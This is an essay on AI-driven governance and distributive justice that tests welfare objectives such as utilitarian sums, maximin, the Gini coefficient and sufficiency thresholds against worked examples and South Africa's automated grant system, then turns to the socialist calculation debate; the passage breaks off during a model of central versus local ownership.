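# Fairness and Equality of Outcomes When an AI Governs a Society

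## What it means for an AI to govern a society

Algorithmic governance is the use of algorithms to make, or largely determine, decisions that bind the members of a society, such as who pays which tax, who receives a benefit and who gets a fine. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. People can write the instructions themselves or have the computer derive them from data, and most of what is now called artificial intelligence (AI) works in the second way. Scholars disagree about what counts as algorithmic governance. Gritsenko (2020), in *Algorithmic governance*, found no common definition, and an article with the same title in *Internet Policy Review* extends the term to content moderation on social media and the management of staff by software.

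*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) defines governing as settling on the norms that make up an institution or community, putting them into practice and, if necessary, enforcing them. When a parliament passes a speed limit, it settles a norm, which the police then put into practice and enforce. In some countries, software took over much of the police's role decades ago, but it has taken over very little of parliament's.

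### Degrees of algorithmic governance

In the mildest form, software advises and an official decides. Some judges consult a machine-learning model, a program that has extracted statistical patterns from past cases, before they grant bail or parole. The judge remains formally in charge, but software can come to make the decisions in practice without any change in the law. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes roughly this change at the Dutch student-grant office. Officials there once knew most of their applicants and judged each case by hand. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision, and the official, who was still formally responsible, pressed a button to accept it. *Algorithmic governance* notes a similar concern about predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur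 and officers may not be in a position to overrule the forecast.

In more automated systems, software decides individual cases by itself. The Netherlands began handling ordinary speeding offences this way in 1990. A camera photographs the licence plate, police staff enter the data into a computer, and the system at a central collection agency issues the fine. No official judges the case unless the driver appeals to the public prosecutor, which few drivers do.

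An AI could instead write the rules. For example, a finance ministry could give an AI the goal of high total income with a small gap between rich and poor, and let it choose the tax rate for every bracket. The AI would test many tax schedules on a simulated population, score each one and keep the best. Researchers have built planners of this kind for toy economies. No government appears to have let one set its taxes, and even Albania's AI "minister" of 2025 was assigned public tenders rather than the tax code. An AI that runs a whole economy, deciding what to produce and who receives it, is a thought experiment. One example is Parson's imaginary planner "Max".

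Governments in 2026 therefore use AI mostly near the bottom of this scale. Henderson and Scrimgeour (2026), in *Algorithmic Government*, a paper for the New Zealand think tank Maxim Institute, cite an EU analysis of 250 cases. Public bodies used AI mainly to improve services, then for internal management, and only rarely to assist with policy decisions. Henderson and Scrimgeour worry about a slow drift in which real authority passes from people to opaque systems while elections carry on as before. That drift would end in algocracy, or rule by algorithms, where people have little effective part in decisions. Algocracy can arise without a planner like Max, since the grant office with its button already had most of its features on a small scale.

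Lazar offers a test for whether the AI itself rules in these cases or only the people behind it do. Under this test, an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and operators could not foresee and control. A speed camera does not meet the test, because Parliament could have worked out its every output in advance and so rules through it. A model that has to interpret a vague instruction, such as "be fair to families", is different, because nobody can say beforehand what it will do with a given family.

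The distinction also matters when interpreting the evidence. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five types: hand-coded rules, "glass-box" models, "black-box" models, general-purpose systems and agentic systems. Its review of highly cited research on the topic found that 31% of papers motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the system they studied could support. Some of the best-documented cases of automated government involve hand-coded rules. These cases provide a lot of evidence about how rules can go wrong when a ministry applies them to citizens, but less about how a learning system would behave in the ministry's place.

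### Fair treatment, equal results and the right to rule

Asking whether rule by an AI would be fair raises three questions. Procedural fairness is fairness in how a decision is made, whatever its result. Equality of outcome is similarity in what people end up with, such as income, health or welfare. Authority concerns whether the ruler has any right to decide.

Automation made Dutch procedures fairer in some ways and less fair in others. Officials at the grant office once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Software does neither, and Bovens and Zouridis take that gain seriously. But drivers who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing once had a chance of a smaller fine. Under the automated system, the law no longer allowed this, and all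 drivers were treated alike by ignoring differences between their cases.

Fairness then depends on which cases count as alike. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been unemployed for more than six months without a break. The rule mentions neither sex nor children, but it may exclude women on maternity leave. *The Political Philosophy of Data and AI* (Zimmermann, Vredenburgh and Lazar, 2022) summarises an argument by Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach that, in an already unjust society, deferring to an algorithm's output is procedurally unfair even when the result isn't bad. Their reason is that past injustice affects who is really similar to whom, and the algorithm captures too little of that injustice. They propose that a human suspend judgement and gather more information, but full automation removes the human who would do this.

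Equal treatment also differs from equal results. A flat €100 speeding fine is the same for every driver, but it takes 10% of a month's income from someone who earns €1,000 a month and 1% from someone who earns €10,000. One can defend the flat fine, as many people would, but only on grounds other than equality of outcome.

Lazar's own example for authority is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. The Board's rulings often seem right, or at least reasonable, and Lazar calls its procedure impeccable. Yet it has no authority to govern, because its power comes from the company's unilateral decision to create it and the people under that power never authorised it. Lazar disagrees with philosophers who think that good ends and good procedure are enough to confer the right to rule.

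### Objectives, measures and agents

An AI needs an objective, a measurable quantity that its makers build or instruct it to maximize. For an AI that governs, the natural candidate is a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's individual welfare into one score for the whole society.

When a computer uses a formula to choose between policies, whoever chose the formula can determine the result, even if the computer makes no error. For example, one policy might leave four people with 20 each, while another leaves them with 10, 20, 30 and 40. (The numbers represent both income and welfare, which is a simplification.) If the formula adds up everyone's welfare, the second policy wins by 100 to 80. If the formula is maximin, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off person does best, the first wins by 20 to 10.

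The Gini coefficient measures how unequally income is distributed, regardless of how much income there is. It is 0 when everyone has the same income, and when one person has all of it, it approaches 1 as the population grows. It equals the average income gap divided by twice the mean income, where the average compares each person with everyone, including themselves. For the incomes 10, 20, 30 and 40, the average gap is 12.5 and the mean is 25, so the coefficient is 12.5 / 50 = 0.25. If one of the four has all 100, the coefficient is 0.75, and if one person has everything in a population of a million, it is 0.999999. Four people with 20 each and four people with 1 each both score 0, so an AI whose only objective was a low Gini coefficient would have no reason to prefer the first society.

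A government can't directly measure much of what it cares about, so it has to use proxies. A proxy is a measurable stand-in, as a bank balance might be for need. Proxies cause trouble wherever they don't accurately reflect what they stand in for.

The last notion comes from economics. A principal is the party that delegates a task, and an agent is the party that carries it out. In a democracy the voters delegate to a legislature, which delegates to a ministry, which delegates to an agency, which hands a specification to programmers. At each step the agent has to fill in whatever the principal left vague, and may have interests of its own. Bovens and Zouridis argue that when case officers left the Dutch offices, their discretion moved to the system designers, who had to decide how to define loose terms and how to join one database to another. The designers also had to decide how to turn the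 rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and the administrative court later rejected their reading of the law.

### One cash grant from aim to appeal

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays poor adults a small monthly sum, which was R350 when the grant began in May 2020 and later rose to R370 (about US$23). A lawsuit over the grant has produced an unusually full record of how one automated decision comes about, from the government's aim to the applicant's appeal. Every step could change who got the money, so there is no single answer to whether an AI would govern fairly. The same software can serve a generous or a mean aim, and problems with the data can defeat a good one.

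Someone first set the objective. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge, Twala (2025), said that the government introduced the grant to relieve hunger among people who could not support themselves after the Covid-19 pandemic. The regulations of April 2022 also made every payment subject to the availability of funds. These aims conflict, because a fall in the number of recipients is a success if the goal is to save money but may be a disaster if the goal is to relieve hunger.

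Officials then had to turn "insufficient means" into a formula, and they chose a threshold of monthly income per person. The threshold was R595 in August 2021, when it applied only on appeal, and fell to R350 in April 2022. After a legal challenge to the cut ended in a settlement, a later version of the rules raised it to R624. Someone living on R500 a month would have counted as having insufficient means under the first and third thresholds but not the second, even if neither their circumstances nor the software had changed.

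From April 2022 people could apply only online, which ruled out some of them before the system assessed their income. The agency then checked each applicant's bank account and several government databases, and relied on the bank check when the two disagreed. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the system took a bank deposit as a sign of income, though it might have been a short-term loan or money held for somebody else. The organisations that brought the case also alleged that the bank check counted payments within a household twice and sometimes registered income that had never arrived. According to the law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), the court also criticised the government's databases as out of date.

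The decision itself was automatic. Twala records that between March and April 2022, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million, and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. The share of applications approved was about 69% in both months, so nearly all of the fall in approvals came from people who did not apply, or did not apply again. The online-only rule may have stopped them, or the lower threshold may have put them off, but the totals cannot separate the two. They do suggest that even a careful audit of the software's refusals would have missed most of the fall.

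Applicants who were refused could appeal, also electronically, but could not submit new evidence. A woman whose loan had been counted as income had no way to show that it was a loan, and the review used the same data that had produced the mistake. The government's lawyers conceded in court that the procedure was too narrow. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks, and required appeals to admit new evidence. According to a summary carried by allAfrica (2026), the court found that the system's design unlawfully excluded millions of otherwise eligible people.

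The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people who have no phone, internet access or digital skills. The National Treasury replied that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, which the state could not afford. That dispute is about how many poor people the state intends to pay, so a more accurate bank check would not settle it.

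## Theories of fair distribution as objectives for an AI

The dispute over the South African grant is about how much a state owes its poor, which an AI can't determine from bank records. Applying a rule consistently doesn't settle the question either. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that software can easily apply a rule uniformly even if the rule puts some people at a disproportionate disadvantage. Someone has to give the AI a standard for outcomes. Philosophers and economists have proposed many, and a few can be written in one line of code.

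Suppose an AI must choose between three policies for a society of four people. The first leaves them with welfare of 10, 20, 30 and 100, the second with 25, 28, 32 and 55, and the third with 24 each. The totals differ because redistribution can change how much people produce.

| Objective | First policy (10, 20, 30, 100) | Second policy (25, 28, 32, 55) | Third policy (24, 24, 24, 24) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
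| Highest sum | 160 | 140 | 96 | First |
| Highest sum of natural logarithms | 13.30 | 14.02 | 12.71 | Second |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 10 | 25 | 24 | Second |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0 | Third |
| Most people with at least 25 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Second |

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) uses figures like these in *Equality or Priority?*, where each unit is an equal benefit whoever receives it. A rise from 9 to 10 does a person as much good as a rise from 99 to 100. The figures therefore stand for welfare rather than money, since an extra €100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A real government would have to estimate them.

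### Adding up welfare

Utilitarianism ranks policies by total welfare. A utilitarian AI would maximise x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where x₁ is the first person's welfare, x₂ the second's, and so on. It would choose the first policy, under which the richest person has 45 more than under the second and the other three have 25 less between them, so the total is 20 higher.

The economist John Harsanyi defended the sum by imagining a person who must choose a society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. With an equal chance of being any of the four people, that person can expect welfare of 40 under the first policy, 35 under the second and 24 under the third, which are the totals divided by four. So if a rational person maximises expected welfare, and the population is fixed, they will rank societies by the sum.

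John Rawls (1999) calls this imagined choice the original position in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. Researchers have since put real people in roughly this situation. Rawls rejected the utilitarian conclusion, partly because of Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. If the state passes over one person because another would get more out of the same resources, it treats the first as a mere means.

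Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, found this reading of Kant forced. Using someone as a means normally involves using their body or abilities for other people's benefit, which is different from denying them a resource to which they had no prior right. The argument would also apply in reverse, because a person whose urgent need gives way to someone else's trivial one could make the same complaint. Harsanyi's reply answers the appeal to Kant fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the person at 10 under the first policy, who gains nothing from someone else having 100.

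### Extra weight for the worse off

Parfit's alternative, which philosophers now call prioritarianism, holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". This priority depends on how badly off people are in absolute terms, not on the gap between them and others. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them.

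In code, this means applying a concave function to each person's welfare before adding up, so that each further unit adds less to the score. Economists often use a family of functions named after Anthony Atkinson, with a parameter ε (epsilon) for aversion to inequality:

W = Σ xᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or W = Σ ln xᵢ when ε = 1.

A small benefit to someone at 10 counts 10^ε times as much as the same benefit to someone at 100. The two benefits count equally when ε is 0, which gives the utilitarian sum. The benefit to the poorer person counts about three times as much when ε is 0.5, ten times as much when it is 1, and a hundred times as much when it is 2. As ε grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

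The objection is that the view doesn't determine ε. Parfit concedes that we must use our judgement to decide how much priority to give the worse off. In the example, the formula favours the first policy if ε is below about 0.43 and the second if it is above that. A ministry could try to infer ε from judgements about particular cases. In one case, which Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel, a parent of two children can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would gain more. On Parfit's figures, the healthy child is at 20 and the disabled child at 10 in the city, and they are at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The formula favours the city only if ε is above about 1.9. Someone who would choose the suburb but prefers the second policy to the first is therefore committed to a value between about 0.43 and 1.9, which is still a wide range.

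When ε is 1, maximising the sum of logarithms is the same as maximising the product of everyone's welfare, which machine learning researchers call Nash welfare. This product is 600,000 for the first policy, 1,232,000 for the second and 331,776 for the third. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) compares Nash welfare with other objectives for systems that learn by trial and error which option to pick for a group. The paper proves that different notions of fairness prioritise incompatible values, so a designer has to choose between them.

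The product also depends on where the welfare scale starts. Adding 100 to every number doesn't change the gaps between people or the rankings under the sum and maximin, but the first policy now has the larger product (about 343 million against 327 million for the second). Income has a natural zero, but it is much less clear what zero welfare is, so someone would need to decide this for an AI using logarithms.

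Utilitarians can use logarithms too, if the numbers are incomes and an extra euro does less good the richer its owner is. A utilitarian official and a prioritarian one might then interpret the same code differently. The difference would matter for someone who benefits unusually little from money, perhaps because of a severe illness. Parfit points out that in such cases utilitarians would sometimes transfer resources to people who are better off, since they would benefit more. On the prioritarian view, a smaller benefit to the sick person could still matter more.

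### Maximin and its critics

Maximin, which maximises min(x₁, …, xₙ), is easier to write down. It selects the second policy, where the worst-off person has 25. Rawls's version is the difference principle, which requires inequalities to be to "the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in Freeman 2024, *A Response*).

The principle makes most sense with equality as its starting point. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, stresses that Rawls measures mutual advantage from an equal division. If all four people start with 24, everyone gains under the second policy, while two lose under the first. If the first policy is the status quo, moving to the second takes 45 from the richest person, who can object that the change does not benefit everyone. Rawls gives that complaint little weight because luck may have produced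 the unequal start. An AI that could make only changes that harm nobody could not reduce the richest person's 100, however they got it.

Harsanyi thought that maximin leads to absurd choices. Suppose a New Yorker has a dull, badly paid job offer at home and an excellent one in Chicago, and must fly to take the Chicago job. The worst outcome of flying is death, so maximin requires the dull job, however unlikely a crash is. The same rule would forbid ever crossing a street. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had already called the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty and the maximin criterion for fair shares "two very different things", and gave reasons for the criterion that do not rely on the rule. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has argued that people in the original position would not choose the difference principle. Motchoulski and Smolenski (2019), in *Principles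 of Collective Choice and Constraints of Fairness*, answer that Gustafsson's models treat a choice for a whole society like an individual's choice for themselves, which assumes what utilitarians need to prove.

Harsanyi argues against the difference principle with a medical example that doesn't depend on a gamble. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient. A defender of Rawls can reply that the principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to doctors' decisions about individual patients.

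That reply doesn't help with taxes, which the principle is meant to govern. Starting from the second policy, suppose a tax change would raise the poorest person from 25 to 26 and cut the richest from 55 to 28. Under maximin, this is an improvement, although one person gains 1 and another loses 27. The sum of logarithms falls, so an AI maximizing that sum would reject the change. Harsanyi admits that the two theories have similar practical implications in most situations. But a maximin AI that searches through millions of policies could well find the exceptions, because losses to people above the minimum don't lower its score as long as nobody falls below the new minimum.

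Strict maximin defines the worst off as a single person. If two policies tie, a refinement called leximin compares the second-worst-off person, then the third. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) notes that most readers take the difference principle to mean leximin, whereas Rawls meant the average or total benefit to a least advantaged group. The two readings can conflict. Suppose one policy gives four people 24 each and another gives them 22, 30, 40 and 50. Maximin favours the first policy. The group version favours the second if the group is the poorer half, whose average is 26 rather than 24. The group version has a practical advantage for a government, because the lowest single figure in a national database may well be a mistake.

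### Strict equality and the levelling-down objection

An AI told only to minimise the Gini coefficient would choose the third policy, which gives each person 24, although all four people are better off under the second. Nobody seriously proposes such an AI, and Parfit's objection is to a more modest view.

Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think it is in itself bad that some are worse off than others. They can also care about total welfare, so they can agree that the second policy is better on the whole. But if the gap is bad in itself, removing it must be good in one respect, even when it benefits no one. Parfit's extreme case is blinding the sighted without helping anybody who is blind. Many people can't believe that anything about this would be good, and this problem for telic egalitarianism is called the levelling-down objection.

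Some egalitarians accept that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that they can resist the objection. Parfit reports that Temkin would not blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters, but still thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin also questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be bad unless it is bad for someone. If the worst mass murderers fared better than saints, that would seem bad even if it were worse for none of them. Parfit concludes that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

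Another reply is that equality matters but never enough to justify levelling down on balance. Parfit calls people who hold this view Moderates and defends them against the charge that their view is trivial. The view is also easy to program as average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient, which gives the policies scores of 22.5, 29.1 and 24. For four people, this score is a weighted sum of their welfare, with weights of 7/16 for the poorest person, 5/16 for the next, then 3/16 and 1/16. Since all the weights are positive, a gain to anyone raises the score, even a gain to the richest that widens the gap. The AI would choose the second policy, but it would rank giving everyone 24 above the first policy.

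A small change in the formula removes that protection. If the score is average welfare minus 100 times the Gini coefficient, the second policy gets 18.2 and the third gets 24, so the AI chooses the third and levels everyone down. Both formulas reward high welfare and penalise inequality, and a minister reading a summary might not notice the difference.

Parfit (2012) later argued that Moderates don't escape the original objection, because they must say that levelling down makes things better in one way. That is a difficulty for philosophers who want to know what makes an outcome good, but it matters less for someone choosing an AI's objective, since the AI acts on the total score. In Parfit's view, prioritarians avoid the objection because they don't treat the gap between people as bad in itself, but *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism* (Persson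 2008) disputes that they have an advantage over egalitarians.

### Making sure that everyone has enough

In *On Inequality*, Harry Frankfurt rejects economic equality as a moral ideal. He defends what he calls the doctrine of sufficiency: "What is morally important is that each should have enough." Once everyone has enough, he argues, it hardly matters in itself that some are richer.

An AI needs a threshold for "enough" and a way of scoring people who fall below it. One option is to count the people who reach the threshold. With a threshold of 25, all four people reach it under the second policy and none do under the third, where everyone misses by 1. If the threshold rises to 60, the AI switches to the first policy, the only one where anybody reaches 60, even though it leaves the poorest person at 10. This method rewards an AI for moving resources from people far below the threshold to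 people just below it.

The AI could instead minimise the total shortfall. At a threshold of 60, the shortfalls are 120, 100 and 144, so it would choose the second policy. This formula is safer, but it still gives no reason to help the person furthest below the threshold first, because one unit reduces the total shortfall by the same amount whoever below the threshold receives it.

The usual philosophical objection to the sufficiency view is that it ignores inequality above the threshold. If the threshold is 25, a society whose members have 25, 28, 32 and 55 is as good as one whose members have 25, 25, 25 and 1,000. *Why not More Equality?* explains why this puzzles anyone who starts from a presumption of equal shares, because inequalities above the threshold need no justification, such as effort or choice. The paper suggests a pragmatic defence, that people who are undecided about those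 inequalities may still have reason to concentrate on insufficiency. That seems sensible for a government with hungry citizens, but it doesn't support Frankfurt's stronger claim, because an egalitarian can also put hunger first.

The doctrine also leaves the threshold undefined. South Africa used three different income thresholds for one grant within a few years, and each excluded a different set of people.

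### Theories that need more than a list of outcomes

Each of these objectives scores a society using only a list of welfare levels. Several important theories of justice can't be expressed this way, because two societies with identical lists may differ in ways that are decisive under those theories.

Robert Nozick's entitlement theory is the clearest case. Under it, a holding is just if its owner acquired it fairly or received it through a fair transfer, such as a sale or a gift. Parfit reports that Nozick denies that most goods are available for anyone to distribute, since particular people already have claims to them. The person with 100 under the first policy may have earned it from willing customers or stolen it, and Nozick would judge the two cases differently.

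Nozick's theory would give an AI no distribution to aim for, though an AI might enforce the theory's rules as constraints on what it may take. Applying the theory requires knowing the history of each holding and remedying past injustice, but property records rarely go back far enough. Leaving incomes alone would not satisfy the theory, because stolen money would stay with the thief. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2025), in *Proportional redistribution*, write this laissez-faire rule as Rᵢ = yᵢ, meaning that each person keeps their own income. They compare it with full redistribution, in which everyone gets an equal share of total income, and with shares in proportion to need.

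Parfit argues, against Nozick, that a windfall such as manna from the sky doesn't belong to someone just because it fell on their land. Ownership claims may have some force within an existing legal system, but the question is which legal system to have.

Luck egalitarians, including Ronald Dworkin and G. A. Cohen, want to remove disadvantages that people did not choose. For Cohen, the purpose of egalitarianism is "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage". An AI with this objective would have to know why someone is badly off. They may have gambled away their savings or been born with an illness, and only the illness clearly entitles them to compensation. A statistician could compare people from similar backgrounds and attribute the remaining differences to choice. But those differences would also reflect luck and other factors missing from the data, so an AI using this method would blame some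 people for things that had happened to them. Parfit also doubts that people are responsible for their own characters in the way that deserving to suffer would require. If the same doubt applies to poverty, no disadvantage is fully voluntary and luck egalitarianism comes close to plain equality.

Amartya Sen proposed judging people's situations by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely. A wheelchair user may need more money than other people to get to work, and comparing incomes would miss this. An AI could measure some capabilities, but it would need a list of them and a weight for each. Suppose one person scores 8 for health and 4 for education, and another scores 5 and 8. If health has 70% of the weight, their totals are 6.8 and 5.9, so the second person is worse off. If health has 40%, the totals are 5.6 and 6.8,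 and the first person is worse off. The choice of weights therefore determines which person maximin would help. Sen left the choice of list and weights largely to public discussion.

### The rest of Rawls's theory, and the place of AI in it

Maximin is only the last part of Rawls's theory, the difference principle, although programmers who build it into software sometimes describe it as Rawlsian. Each person must first have the same adequate set of basic liberties, including freedom of conscience, political liberties and the protection of the rule of law. Positions must then be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people of similar ability have roughly equal prospects whatever their class, race or sex. The difference principle applies only after both requirements are met.

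For an AI, this order works as a series of filters. Suppose the second policy is possible only if the state assigns people to jobs by force. A pure maximin planner would still choose it, because its lowest score is 25. A Rawlsian planner would reject it, however much it raised anyone's welfare, and of the other two would choose the policy that gives everyone 24. The economist Kenneth Arrow questioned whether Rawls's general starting point leads to this priority for liberty, or to maximin.

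Rawls also limited the principles to what he called the basic structure, the way a society's major institutions fit together and divide the benefits of cooperation. It includes the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it now includes AI as well.

Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, starts from the claim that institutions consist of people and technology interacting. A welfare office that adopts an eligibility algorithm becomes a different institution, because the algorithm changes who can get help and on what terms. Gabriel then argues that some AI systems meet two grounds on which Rawls applies principles of justice to a practice.

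One ground is background justice. Many separate transactions, each acceptable, can add up over time to inequality so great that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. Taxes and public services counteract this, and AI now helps run them. Algorithms can also speed up the growth of inequality. Gabriel cites Frank Pasquale's observation that when a credit-scoring system labels someone a risk, their loan becomes more expensive, which makes them more likely to default. The other ground is a profound effect on people's life chances, which systems that decide who gets food aid or housing almost certainly have.

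If Gabriel is right, the institutions that use such systems must justify them publicly, in terms that people with different moral beliefs could accept, and a company's private goals are not enough. The difference principle also requires them to choose the feasible design that does the most for the worst off. If one design would raise the worst-off person from 10 to 15 and another feasible design would raise them to 18, the first fails even though it improves on the status quo. Letting companies build what they like and compensating the losers later is not enough either, since money can't fully repair lost standing or self-respect.

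The argument is convincing for software that allocates benefits across a whole country, and more so for an AI that sets the rules. Gabriel leaves open whether all the same principles apply to AI outside these central institutions, such as search engines. But there is a problem even in the central cases, because Gabriel asks whether each system does the most it can for the least advantaged member "of that system".

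### Maximin in each system separately

Applying maximin separately in each system can leave the worst-off person in a society worse off than they could have been, because the worst-off person in one system may be doing well in another. Suppose a benefits agency and a housing agency each use an AI that follows maximin for two citizens, Ana and Ben. The benefits AI can give them 2 each, or give Ana 1 and Ben 9. The housing AI can give them 2 each, or give Ana 9 and Ben 1. Both AIs choose equal shares, since a minimum of 2 is better than a minimum of 1, and Ana and Ben end up with a total of 4 each. If both had chosen the unequal option, each citizen would have had 10.

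Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, pointed out that a principle can hold in every part without holding in the whole. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to Franke, also holds that applying the difference principle locally is not enough to make a society fair. The problem isn't unique to maximin. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, had already shown that distributions that are fair in isolation can add up to an unfair whole, and that unfair ones can cancel out. For example, if ten agencies each give one indivisible item to the person with the slightly stronger claim, and that is the same person every time, that person gets all ten.

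The damage local maximin does depends on whether the same people lose everywhere. If the housing AI's unequal option had also given Ana 1 and Ben 9, the unequal options together would have left Ana with 2 and Ben with 18. Equal shares in each agency, which left each citizen with 4, would then have been better by Rawls's standard. Real disadvantages often do fall on the same people. A person with a bad credit score may pay more for a loan, fall behind on it and then struggle to rent a flat. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that local maximin guarantees a fair society, but it doesn't show that local maximin usually makes the worst off poorer.

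Rawls judged institutions together, as one scheme. An AI could do this for Ana and Ben by comparing all four combinations of options and picking the one in which the worse-off person does best. With 50 systems and two options in each, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. The AI would also need to know how every system affects every person, and somebody would have to give it control over all the systems.

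## Whether an AI could plan and redistribute for a whole economy

Even with a settled objective, an AI that managed all of a society's institutions together would need to know a great deal about people and predict roughly how they would respond to its decisions. Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether any central planner could do this. The debate was about socialism, and computers entered it late, but most of the objections to central planning also apply to an AI planner.

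### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a state that owned all the factories, land and machines could not use them efficiently. Suppose a planner can get the same electricity from a dam, which takes 50,000 tonnes of concrete, or from a coal plant, which takes 5,000 tonnes of steel and a supply of coal every year. To choose between them, the planner needs to know what else the economy could do with those materials. In a market, prices reflect that information because owners bid against one another for materials. If the state owns everything, nobody bids, so no genuine prices form and the planner can't compare the two options.

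The Polish economist Oskar Lange accepted in the 1930s that planners need prices, but thought they could find them by trial and error. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price for a good such as steel, and firms treat it as fixed. If firms order 60 tonnes at a price of 20 and the mills offer only 40, the board raises the price. At 25, orders and supply might both be 50 tonnes, so the board leaves the price there. Doing this for every good could in principle lead to the same allocation as competitive markets. Lange left wages and consumer goods to the market, and Parson (2020), in *Max*, calls the result "an odd, under-specified hybrid". Critics also pointed out that Lange assumed managers would follow the board's rules but gave them no reason to.

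Friedrich Hayek moved the debate from calculation to knowledge in a 1945 essay. As *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs the argument, no one mind can have all the facts a planner needs, because they are scattered across society in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Many also concern a particular time and place. A baker may know that yesterday's muffins will sell at half price before ten o'clock but not after. By the time a ministry received a report of this, it would be too late to sell them. In a market, the baker only has to change the price. Prices also let people respond to facts they never learn. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and manufacturers use less of it, whether or not they have heard about the mine.

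In his last reply, published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy. Parson thinks the dispute couldn't be resolved at the time because both sides were guessing about future technology. But computing power could answer only part of Hayek's argument, because a faster computer can solve more equations but can't fill in numbers that nobody has reported.

*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) states Mises's problem in formal logic and proves it undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every possible economy and policy objective, whether some allocation achieves the objective. This result is less damaging to planners than it sounds, because a government has only one economy to run and can improve on the present allocation without knowing whether a perfect one exists. The paper does not rule out a planner that knows everybody's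 preferences and can foresee the future.

### When AI makes local knowledge transferable

The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument, though he still allowed that Hayek could have been right about decentralisation (Acemoglu, 2023). *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) turns this suggestion into a model with explicit conditions.

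The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. All three decide how much effort to invest, for instance in learning a neighbourhood's tastes, and no contract can specify that effort in advance. Afterwards they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds by joining, taken over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns the café's ovens could earn something alone if negotiations failed, which raises the manager's share and gives them more reason to invest.

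Two numbers determine which kind of ownership is better for a manager's incentives. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter α (alpha) is the fraction of the effort's value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns the ovens and to 1/6 + α/2 if the manager does. Central ownership therefore gives the stronger incentive when

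λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could obtain 20% of the value alone, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by more than 1.6. But headquarters also invests more when it owns the ovens, so central ownership can produce the larger total even when the multiplier is 1.6 or lower.

The model represents Hayek's argument by assuming that only the manager can hold the local knowledge and that the ovens are useless without it. If headquarters owns the ovens under this assumption, its own incentives don't improve and the managers lose their fallback, so local ownership always produces more. The assumption no longer holds if AI software can extract a neighbourhood's tastes from sales records. Headquarters can then own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the condition above applies again.

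Headquarters must also be able to process what it knows. With N cafés, of which it can process K, central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, central control is justified only if λ, the gain from coordination, exceeds about 12 when headquarters can process 10 cafés, 2.4 when it can process 50, and 1.2 when it can process all of them. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can process, so even modest gains from coordination can justify central control.

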